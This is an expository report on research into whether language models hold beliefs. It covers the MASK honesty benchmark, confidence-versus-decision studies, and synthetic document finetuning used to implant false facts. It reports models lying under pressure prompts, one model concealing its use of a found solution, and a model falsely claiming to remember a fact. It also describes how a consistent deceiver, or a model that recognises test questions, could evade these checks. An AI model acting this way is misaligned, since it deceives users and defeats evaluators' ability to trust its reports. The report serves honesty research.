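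Smolin and Wilder found this kind of shift in real models. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to act when the prompt presented the choice as a bet than when it presented the same stakes another way. In the strongest models these differences largely disappeared, and the thresholds were closer to those the prompts implied. A dislike of risk could also explain the weaker models' behavior, so Smolin and Wilder don't call them irrational. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) measures a model's beliefs in order to infer what it values, because a choice reflects the costs of error as well as the belief.

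A model whose stated confidence is good can still do badly if it uses the wrong threshold for answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models that could decline to answer and faced heavy penalties for mistakes. Their stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering anyway. They lost far more than they would have if someone had used those confidence figures to decide when they should decline.

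### Where statements and decisions come apart

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test by asking whether a stated probability reflects all the information the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses 40 of them as ill and the other 60 as healthy. If 20 of the 40 turn out to have the disease but only 10 of the 60 do, the diagnoses separated the patients better than the probabilities did, so the model used information in its diagnoses that its stated probabilities left out.

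Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and problem, the model's decision contained information about the patient's condition that its stated probability lacked. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other three. For two of those three, the margin of error included zero.

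They also checked whether a model's decisions moved towards diagnosing the disease as its stated probability rose. This test makes no assumption about how much weight the model gives to a missed case. Only one combination, Llama on fever, clearly failed. Nine showed a clear shift in the right direction, and the results for the other six were compatible with no shift between some levels of probability.

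These results conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they first seem to, because a stated probability can predict most decisions and still omit some information. Each report is also partly random, so a decision based on the same belief can contain information that the report lost by chance. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of Yamin's first test with *z* estimated from all 16 answers, which averages out much of this randomness. In highly capable models, the decisions then contained little information beyond *z*, below 5 per cent on Smolin and Wilder's relative measure.

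In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reported much larger mismatches. They asked seven models for their confidence about future events, then gave them the current prices on the forecasting site Metaculus and an imaginary $100 to bet. No model bet in line with its stated confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT-4o models bet against theirs in most cases. The models had mostly bet correctly in a simpler test with a coin toss. Their bets on future events were more consistent with each other than with their stated confidence, since they chose the same sides about 90 per cent of the time when the researchers changed how they should value money.

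The right side of such a bet depends on the price as well as the belief. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance should bet against it if the market price is 90 per cent. A model that always backed the likelier outcome would get this wrong, and a fair coin couldn't reveal the mistake because neither side is likelier. A market price also reflects what other forecasters think, so a model may reasonably move its forecast towards the price, which would make the direction of its bet more sensitive to chance. Smolin and Wilder's odds contained no such information because the experimenters chose them.

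Pal and colleagues also ran two tests that don't depend on market prices. In the first, a model could answer a trivia question itself or call a search tool that was guaranteed to be right. Models tended to search more when they were less confident, but the relationship was moderate overall and close to zero for some combinations of model and measurement. In the second, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models defended their answers somewhat more often when they were confident in them, again with many exceptions. The models with downloadable weights became more consistent on one measure when the researchers asked them to add a confidence percentage to their answers.

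| Study | Models | What had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | One hidden number and 16 answers | Good fit for capable models, poor for weaker ones |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 (two settings), DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | Stated probability and all relevant information in the decision | Always incomplete, with mostly small gaps except for Llama |
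| Pal and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Confidence and bets, searches or replies to a challenge | Frequent mismatches |

The models Pal tested are older than the strongest ones Smolin and Wilder tested, which probably explains part of the difference. Capability alone doesn't explain it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Across Pal's tests, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with performance on the task but only 0.17 with calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with well-calibrated confidence will act on it. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may have missed the beliefs the models acted on, or that the models may have had no fixed beliefs.

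Their search test is also closer to ordinary use than most of this evidence. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the decisions were multiple-choice answers to hypothetical questions, given after an instruction to reason first. High concordance there doesn't show that an agent working for hours with real tools will follow its stated probabilities equally well.

### Beliefs that do not follow Bayes' theorem

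Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how models change their probabilities in response to evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of having a disease, and is then given a test result that is twice as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Bayes' theorem doubles the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46 per cent. A model that moves to 60 per cent has updated too far. But it will still do well on Smolin and Wilder's test if it then makes the screening and betting decisions that fit a 60 per cent chance.

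Chen and colleagues measured how far models' updates were from Bayesian updates. Some methods of presenting evidence to a model produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to produce updates that followed a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. This suggests that the probabilities the models supplied for the calculation were wrong, since exact calculation doesn't correct errors in its inputs.

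Yamin and colleagues similarly found that models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily give coherent probabilities. For example, a patient's overall probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to smoke. On checks of this kind, the models typically had much larger errors than a statistical baseline. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) had already found that models' probabilities violated the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. As with people, such incoherence is weak evidence that a model has no beliefs, but it is a better reason to avoid combining several of the model's figures in a calculation.

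### The model, the conversation or the character

A tester may compare answers from different conversations, and these may not express a single set of beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Stronger models mostly followed these rules within a single dialogue.

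Training on many people's writing could produce this pattern. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small language model trained on an artificial encyclopedia whose authors held conflicting beliefs. The model could write an individual text consistent with one author's views, but its texts contradicted each other, so no single set of beliefs fitted the model as a whole.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out the main candidates for what holds a chatbot's beliefs. They report that David Chalmers looks for something that handles the conversation, persists through it as a unified system and has the coherent beliefs and desires it appears to have. He rejects the trained model, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations and doesn't change during one. If a user mentions a nut allergy, for example, the chatbot can take it into account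 when suggesting a recipe later in that conversation, but the trained model hasn't changed. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres and each chip handles many conversations at once.

The remaining candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers a slightly broader candidate, the thread, which continues even if the company switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch replaces one mind with another, if there are minds here at all. The new model reads the transcript but has to build its own internal states. They cite an experiment in which Claude, asked for a line that rhymed with "grab it", internally represented "rabbit" before starting the line. A different model taking over halfway through the line might finish with another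 word, because the plan was never in the transcript.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a belief can vary between conversations about the same case. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. After each reasoning text, they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the reasoning texts. In a game of Werewolf, for example, a model might focus on a player's evasive answers in one text and then give five high estimates, but think of an innocent explanation in another and give five low ones.

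Yamin and colleagues also predicted decisions from probabilities stated after the same reasoning and after different reasoning about the same case. The same reasoning generally gave better predictions, sometimes by a large margin, but different reasoning still gave useful ones. Both the trained model and the conversation therefore contribute to what the system believes. The best way to predict what a chatbot will do about a patient is to ask for its probabilities in the conversation where it will decide. But stating a number may itself influence the decision, which is why they asked for probabilities and decisions separately.

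A conversation may also contain more than one persona, which Beckmann and Butlin define as a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They used a conversation that leads the model Qwen 3 32B to drop its usual assistant persona and claim to be conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then made the stored internal states from its earlier replies more like the assistant's, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. If beliefs belong to a persona, this conversation had two believers in succession. Beckmann and Butlin don't settle the matter, and they note that the new persona can still draw on everything stored under the previous one.

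Some roles are not personas in this sense. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which a model's internal representations of truth stayed largely intact when it played historical figures, but changed more when training on harmful examples altered its character more deeply.

### A consistent deceiver

Smolin and Wilder see their results as support for tests of lying such as Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, which need to compare a model's statements with its beliefs. But the results don't show that the model really holds the inferred beliefs, and none of Smolin and Wilder's tasks gave it a reason to deceive anyone.

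Suppose a model's credence that the 70-year-old has kidney disease is 0.2, but its goal is to have the clinic screen as many people as possible. It gives a probability of 0.6, recommends screening and accepts every bet that someone with a credence of 0.6 would accept. Smolin and Wilder's method would infer a *z* of about 0.6, and all 16 answers would fit that value. Yamin and colleagues say their tests would not rule out deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

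Medical records could show that the model's probabilities are too high across many patients, but not whether the model is deceiving or honestly overestimating the risk. To tell the two apart, a tester would need a decision in which deceiving would work against the model's goals, like the shop chatbot's choice of whether to pack a case, or one that the model doesn't recognise as involving the same belief. All 13 of Smolin and Wilder's decisions were openly about the event whose probability the model had to state, so a deceptive model would have known which answers had to agree.

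## How do tests tell a lie from an error, and a held belief from a recited one?

To tell whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake, or whether a fluent answer expresses a belief or only repeats a text, a tester needs evidence of what the system believes besides the answer itself. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark treats the system's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. Other researchers train a false claim into a model, then measure how far the model uses and defends it.

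### One question through MASK

Ren and colleagues built each example around a proposition they could check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). Suppose the system prompt tells a model that it is press officer to a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty, and the user asks for a sentence about 2020 for a press release. This pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood without telling it to lie. The model writes that less than 5 per cent of Americans were poor that year.

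The tester also asks the model about the poverty rate three times with no press office in the prompt. Because this proposition has a yes-or-no answer, the tester adds two indirect questions, perhaps about how many Americans were poor. If these answers conflict or show no knowledge, the verdict is "no belief".

A second language model, the judge, then classifies each reply as "above 5 per cent", "not above 5 per cent" or no clear answer. A reply that begins "some people say" counts as unclear, while "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a definite claim. Finally, a simple program checks whether the statement and the belief agree, because Ren and colleagues found the judge unreliable at deciding this directly.

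| Press release | Neutral answers | Verdict on honesty | Verdict on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not above 5% | Above 5%, consistently | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5%, consistently | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Above 5%, consistently | Honest | Accurate |
| No clear answer | Above 5%, consistently | Evasive | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Inconsistent | No belief | No belief |

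The same false press release can therefore be a lie or an error, depending on the neutral answers. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to check the judge. Verdicts based on their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time, so about one verdict in seven was doubtful.

Chance can also produce an apparent lie. Suppose a model answers "above" nine times in ten, whatever the prompt. All three of its answers to the direct, neutral questions will be "above" in 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of cases. In a tenth of those cases, the press release will contradict them by chance. About 7 per cent of all examples would therefore count as lies even though the pressure had no effect. The indirect questions remove some of these false positives, and there are fewer when the model answers more consistently.

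### The results of March 2025

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Ren and colleagues first used it to test 30 models. People wrote the pressure prompts by hand because automatically generated ones were poor and too similar. Some prompts push the model to misreport a well-known fact, invent a statistic or stand by a falsehood it has already stated. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation. In one group, the system prompt supplies the facts the model has a reason to hide, so the tester needs no neutral questions.

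The table gives the results for four of the models. "Neither" covers evasive answers and cases with no belief. The last column is the share of lies among the examples judged either honest or lying.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate | Lies among clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |
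| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lying rate, but it knew little and seldom gave a definite answer that it could contradict. When it did reach a clear verdict, it lied about half the time. The benchmark's honesty score is 100 per cent minus the lying rate, so this model scored 87 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.

This affects how to read the finding that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The negative correlation between computation and honesty weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. The evidence that larger models are less honest is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are no more honest.

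A single run can miss lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of examples on one run, but under the stricter measure, which used ten runs, it lied at least once in 42.1 per cent of examples.

If the contradictions were only random errors, they would not correlate with how much a model values honesty. Ren and colleagues tested this by asking models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes lied less on MASK. The correlation was about −0.52 across all examples and stronger without the no-belief examples. This is some evidence that MASK measures a disposition as well as noise.

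### Scores in 2026

Newer Claude models contradict themselves much less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports MASK honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for that model, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. The nearest earlier figure is 73 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it comes from all 1,500 examples, while Anthropic uses only the public ones. A developer may train on public examples, even by accident. Scale AI, which helped create MASK, keeps a private set of 500 for its own evaluation.

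Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 has a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when system prompts steered it toward such claims. It recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but went along with it because of the prompt and because it considered the response "low-harm".

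Lack of knowledge does not explain Mythos 5.1's lower honesty score on MASK. On a closed-book quiz, its net score was within the margin of error of its predecessor's and ahead of all other Claude models. In Anthropic's automated audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated situations, it also invented fewer user requests and file contents than earlier models and less often claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. A model's MASK honesty can fall while it makes fewer false statements elsewhere, because MASK measures only what a model does when pushed to contradict itself.

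MASK also does not measure deception by omission. In another of Anthropic's tests, the files already contained the solution to a coding task. In 70.1 per cent of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user. It could do this without stating anything it believed to be false, so MASK would not count it.

The dishonesty rates in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) are far lower still, at 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6 and 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5. Grok Code Fast 1, an earlier xAI coding model, had a rate of 71.9 per cent, which the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out was above the company's own limit of 50 per cent. But the new figures come from MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK that doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Without scores under the old rule, nobody can tell how much of the drop came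 from better behaviour rather than the change in grading.

### Lying, or writing what the prompt asks for

The change of rule raises a serious objection to MASK. A model that writes a speech on request claiming the moon landing was faked may be doing what a novelist or advertising copywriter does. If it isn't asserting that the landing was faked, it isn't lying, even though it would answer differently when asked neutrally.

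To exclude such cases, Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction, silly requests such as saying that the moon is made of cheese, and prompts that directly told the model to lie. They avoided stock names such as John Doe, which could suggest to a model that nobody would be deceived. They also left out claims that "new evidence" supported the falsehood, because a model might reasonably change its belief in response. Their announcement, *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, describes the remaining cases as ones where honesty is expected and a false output could deceive a user or an audience.

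These choices make an intention to deceive more plausible, but the test doesn't check for one. Ren and colleagues say they built the intent into the examples. Whether that works depends on whom the model is addressing. A user who asks for disinformation knows it is false, so the model deceives at most the people who read it later. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot whether a camera is waterproof can't see the chatbot's instructions. If the chatbot knowingly gives a false answer, it is much harder to describe this as writing on request.

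Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its own earlier responses, using a follow-up question designed to release it from the role in the prompt. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. About 67 per cent of GPT-4o's clear verdicts in the main experiment were lies, so a model that admitted lying every time would have matched about 67 per cent. The result is better than that, and it suggests that GPT-4o could often identify its own false statements as false, which an honest mistake would not allow. (Whether such admissions deserve trust in general is a separate problem.)

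The check is weaker evidence against the objection that the model was playing a role, because an actor who steps off the stage will also say that his lines were untrue. Another experiment by Ren and colleagues fits this objection rather well. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of Llama 2 7B and 13B by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent, so the models stated some of their falsehoods only when the prompt didn't ask for the truth.

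The objection is a strong one for someone who wants to know whether a particular model is a liar, and some of the answers MASK labels as lies should probably be called something milder. It matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. If a prompt the user can't see can make a chatbot contradict what it believes, its answer is poor evidence of its belief, whether we call that answer a lie or a performance.

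### When the neutral answer is false too

MASK's comparison works only if the neutral answers are sincere. Like Smolin and Wilder's method, it can't detect a model that deceives consistently. If a press officer model knows the true poverty rate but gives the same false answer in both conditions, MASK counts it as honest but mistaken, as in the second row of the table of verdicts.

A neutral prompt removes the reasons to lie that the tester added, but not those that come from training, such as a reward for telling people what they like to hear. A model that recognises the neutral questions as part of a test could also give the same answer whether or not the tester has added a reason to lie.

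To hide a true belief in both conditions, a model must give a false neutral answer, so the accuracy score limits how often this can happen when the tester can check the facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's neutral answers were accurate on 82.2 per cent of the examples, so it can have hidden a true belief in both conditions on at most 17.8 per cent. Ignorance and examples on which it had no belief must account for much of that. But there is no such limit when the tester doesn't know the truth, for example if the question is what the model would do if nobody were watching.

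### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing which belief to teach a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models 24 false facts and then measured whether the models treated them like things learned in the ordinary way. A neutral question couldn't show this, because a model can repeat a sentence it has only memorised.

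Their most successful method was synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all assume some claim is true. One of the false claims was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has several steps:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where bakers do use 450°F, with background and consequences.
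2. A language model plans many kinds of documents that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then writes and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same marker at the start of every synthetic document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the trained model tends to bring up the claim when nobody has asked about it.
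4. They train the model on the mixture, which here contained 40,000 documents of each kind.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. In one, they put the false fact into the system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts that Claude wrote. In the other, they used an editing technique that finds where a network stores a fact and overwrites it, for example changing the temperature attached to "cake baking" from 350°F to 450°F. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

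The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted reported events that the model could have read about, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson joining the LIV tour. "Subtle" falsehoods sound right to a layman, for instance that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" ones contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. (In reality it follows an inverse square law, so at twice the distance the force is a quarter as strong. Under an inverse cube law it would be an eighth.)

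### Which beliefs survived

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. They tested generality by giving the model related tasks that did not mention the claim. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. They tested robustness by challenging the model. They also used probes to see whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembled that of a true statement.

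| Method and type of claim | Used in related tasks | Kept when challenged | Read as true by an ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | Often given up | Usually |
| Editing a stored fact | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents, plausible claim | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Synthetic documents, egregious claim | Less often | Less often | Less often |

Models given a false claim in the system prompt acted much as if they believed it. A model that had only read about 450°F in its prompt still used the figure in its plans and estimates, much as a model playing a ship's captain can work out how the captain would travel. But when the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what they actually believed, prompted models often went back to the truth, while models trained on synthetic documents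 mostly kept the false claim.

Those models also kept their position when another language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. They often tried to persuade the other model, using details from the invented documents. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B more and more room to reason before it answered, with almost no effect. In one case it noted that 350°F was the usual advice and still concluded that 450°F was best. Models that settled on a conclusion early in their reasoning rarely reversed it.

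The belief about gravity was less stable. A model trained on documents describing an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when shown a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with it, such a model could identify the law as false. Under this report's definition, a belief has to shape answers across many contexts, and this one changed with the task. MASK's neutral questions might well not have revealed this inconsistency, since the model could have given the same false answer to several direct questions about gravity.

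Neither generality nor robustness is enough by itself to show that a system believes a claim. A good role-player can use a claim in related tasks without believing it, and a system trained to repeat a slogan could keep repeating it under any challenge without being able to use it in related tasks. A claim that passes both tests is harder to explain as recitation. Robustness isn't always desirable, because a system with good judgement would give up a false belief when the arguments against it were strong.

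A judge model decided whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one, and the researchers skipped the answers it found ambiguous, which makes the results look somewhat tidier than they were. The results for recent events are also weak evidence that the teaching worked. The researchers had chosen surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so even a model with no extra training often favoured the false version, in which nothing happened.

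The probes' results depended on their training. A probe trained to separate true from false statements about general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though their answers changed under challenge. Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder by training probes on implanted facts, using a smaller model that had learned 20 false and 20 true ones. These probes identified most of the false facts, including ones left out of their training. They failed on all the claims about events after the training data and on three of the five about earlier events.

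Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up that style.

### One model for thousands of false facts

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for every false belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact they placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 fields, along with documents that treated each one as true, and trained models on the documents with the matching fact placed before each. They tested their main model, the small Qwen3 8B, on facts it had not seen in training.

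An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. The original model almost always mentioned the prompt when it went along with a false fact, and its belief rate on simple questions was only 0.09. The rate on unseen facts was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in that range added about 0.1 to the rate.

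In one example, the slot contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The model wrote in its reasoning that it "remembered" the founding in 1995, took the current year to be 2023 and answered 28. This behaviour counts towards the belief rate, but the statement about remembering was untrue, because the model had read the claim in its prompt. A model can therefore have a high belief rate while giving false reports of where its beliefs came from.

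The figure of 0.86 is for unseen facts from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public collections, the rate was lower, though it rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. When a user twice insisted that reliable sources disagreed, the model gave up its claims more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on the supplied facts about 90 per cent of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. Sutradhar and Roger interpret this as the model mostly following the slot. They also expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because such models know more and may notice the conflict.

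The new method did have one clear advantage. Sutradhar and Roger's model could still distinguish real people, places and things from fictional ones fairly well, while models trained on documents about one false fact had lost much of this ability. Beliefs implanted the ordinary way may therefore seem deep partly because the training weakens the model's general ability to distinguish what is real.

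### Looking for "false" inside the network

A model might learn to act on a supplied claim and still represent it internally as false. Sutradhar and Roger looked for this with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a network's internal state is pointing towards partway through its calculation.

Let *h* be the list of numbers for a token at a middle layer. The lens replaces all the later layers with a single table of numbers, *J*, which approximates how small changes in *h* affect the final list. The scores for the possible next tokens are then

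scores = *W* · norm(*Jh*),

where norm rescales the list and *W* is the network's own table for converting it into token scores. The researchers fitted *J* on the original model, using a small set of general texts, and then measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared as a model went through an answer.

In the original model, these words appeared far more strongly when the slot held a false fact than when the prompt was empty. A model trained on documents about one false fact reacted the same way to other false facts, but not to that one. The model trained to accept facts from the slot reacted to a false fact there much as it did to a true one. The slot itself made a difference, since the words were more noticeable when the same false statement was elsewhere in the system prompt.

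For this comparison, the original model was given answers the trained model had written, because it would not have produced them itself. Using the same text for both models makes the comparison fairer. But the lens shows only whether a model is close to producing certain words, and a model could treat a claim as false without activating any of them. The result is consistent with the trained model having accepted the fact, but doesn't prove it.

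### Training on the measure

After the document training, the model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the slot or the system prompt. The belief rate rose further and on some tests matched the rate for models trained on a single fact.

This made the rate harder to interpret, because the reward covered the written reasoning as well as the answer and so trained the model on almost exactly what the researchers were measuring. The researchers note that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the slot without believing the fact more firmly. They therefore tested the model on kinds of questions that the reward had not covered, and used the Jacobian lens partly because they no longer trusted behaviour alone. The extra training made results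 slightly worse on questions that took the real fact for granted, where a firmer belief should have helped.

They do not claim belief for facts about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. If a model behaves differently after being told in its prompt that nobody is testing it, it may believe the statement or just be going along with it. In early trials of such scenarios, the slot worked no better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

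If a developer trained a model on prompts like MASK's, its honesty score could rise because the model became more honest under pressure, or because it learned to give the neutral questions the same false answer it gives under pressure. The developer couldn't tell which had happened from the score alone.

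## Does believing what a speaker says require a track record?

The tests described so far require many prompts and a way to check the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question usually has neither, but still has to decide whether to believe the reply. People face the same decision with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a friend and a stranger who both say that your team won last night. You know that the friend is a highly reliable sports reporter, so you have good reason to believe her. You don't know whether the stranger is reliable, and philosophers disagree about whether you may believe him.

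A track record is only one kind of reason to trust a speaker. If a stranger tells you about a match, knowing his track record would help, but so would having seen him leave the stadium in a team scarf.

### Reasons to think the speaker reliable

Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a statement reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no defeater, or reason for doubt, that she can't answer. The position goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Its name comes from the idea that learning from others reduces to perception, memory and inference. A listener hears the words, remembers how often such statements have turned out true, and infers that this one probably is. Many reductionists worry that requiring no positive reasons would permit gullibility, because a listener could then justifiably believe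 a random blogger merely because she knew nothing against him.

Global reductionists say that a listener needs reasons to think testimony is generally reliable. When a friend says he has a new puppy, she can reason that people mostly say true things, so he probably has one. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that she couldn't establish the general claim without relying on testimony. If she checks what Alice says by asking Bill, and checks Bill by asking Carly, then to check Carly she must either go back to Alice and Bill, which is circular, or find a fourth person, who needs checking too. She could check the facts herself, but testimony covers history, medicine and biology, and nobody has the time or equipment to confirm more than a tiny part of that.

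Elizabeth Fricker, another reductionist, thinks that the reliability of testimony varies too much across subjects for a single overall level to be useful. Local reductionists like her therefore ask for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Suppose the friend has announced new pets before, and each time the listener visited and saw the animal. These checks give her a track record in the sense used here, which she compiled herself. She might also rely on a general observation, such as that people who stop to talk about their pets are usually telling the truth.

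Small children are a problem for local reductionism. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to confirm much of what her parents say, but she surely learns from them. Another problem is the case of a traveller who arrives in a new country and asks the first person she sees where her hotel is. He says it is three blocks down the road. She knows next to nothing about him, or about how honestly people there answer such questions, but it still seems reasonable to believe him. The philosopher Tim Kenyon replies that the context can provide reasons to believe even an unknown speaker. Presumably people who live on a street tend to know where its hotels are, and gain little from misdirecting tourists.

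Some critics also cite social psychology research suggesting that people are bad at noticing when a statement is false. If listeners must be able to spot signs of falsehood to be justified in believing a speaker, they are justified in believing much less than they think. Other researchers dispute this reading of the evidence. If the critics are right about the psychology, a reductionist has more reason to want checked statements rather than a general impression that the speaker is honest.

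### A right to believe unless there is reason for doubt

Non-reductionists such as Coady and Tyler Burge hold that a listener has a presumptive right to believe what she is told. She loses that right only if she has a reason for doubt that she can't answer. On this view, the traveller can follow directions to her hotel and the child can learn from her parents without checking anything first.

Thomas Reid, an early defender of this view, compared testimony with perception. Nobody has to prove that her eyes are reliable before she believes there is a mug on the desk. Reid thought we have a similar reason to believe testimony without first proving that the speaker is reliable. In his view, God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to have some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

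The philosopher Jennifer Lackey tests the presumption with a case about aliens. You see some aliens drop a notebook written in what appears to be English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence that this is false or that aliens are dishonest, so non-reductionism seems to give you a presumptive right to believe it. Critics of non-reductionism say that believing it would be irrational, because you don't know whether aliens keep diaries or write novels, or whether they use these words as we do.

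Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that the listener must be alert to defeaters. In another of Lackey's cases, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, and would have done so even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving. Requiring alertness excludes Quinn's case, but it helps less with the notebook, because a reader who knows nothing about aliens doesn't know what warning signs to look for.

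### True statements from a speaker who does not believe them

In one hybrid view, which Fricker has defended, adults need positive reasons to believe a speaker, but young children don't. In Lackey's hybrid view, the listener needs enough reasons of her own that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter. The listener's reasons can be much weaker than a local reductionist would demand, because they don't have to justify the belief by themselves. The notebook's reader has no such reasons, so on this view the reader isn't justified in believing it.

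A speaker can be reliable without believing what she says. Lackey describes Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to ten-year-olds. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution and doesn't believe them, but in class she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her, and Lackey argues that they come to know it from what she said.

Stella's lesson separates the two inferences with which this report began. A pupil who infers that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* is right, and a pupil who infers that Stella believes it is wrong. On this subject her sincerity and competence are both 0, so the earlier formula gives a reliability of

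0 × 0 + (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1.

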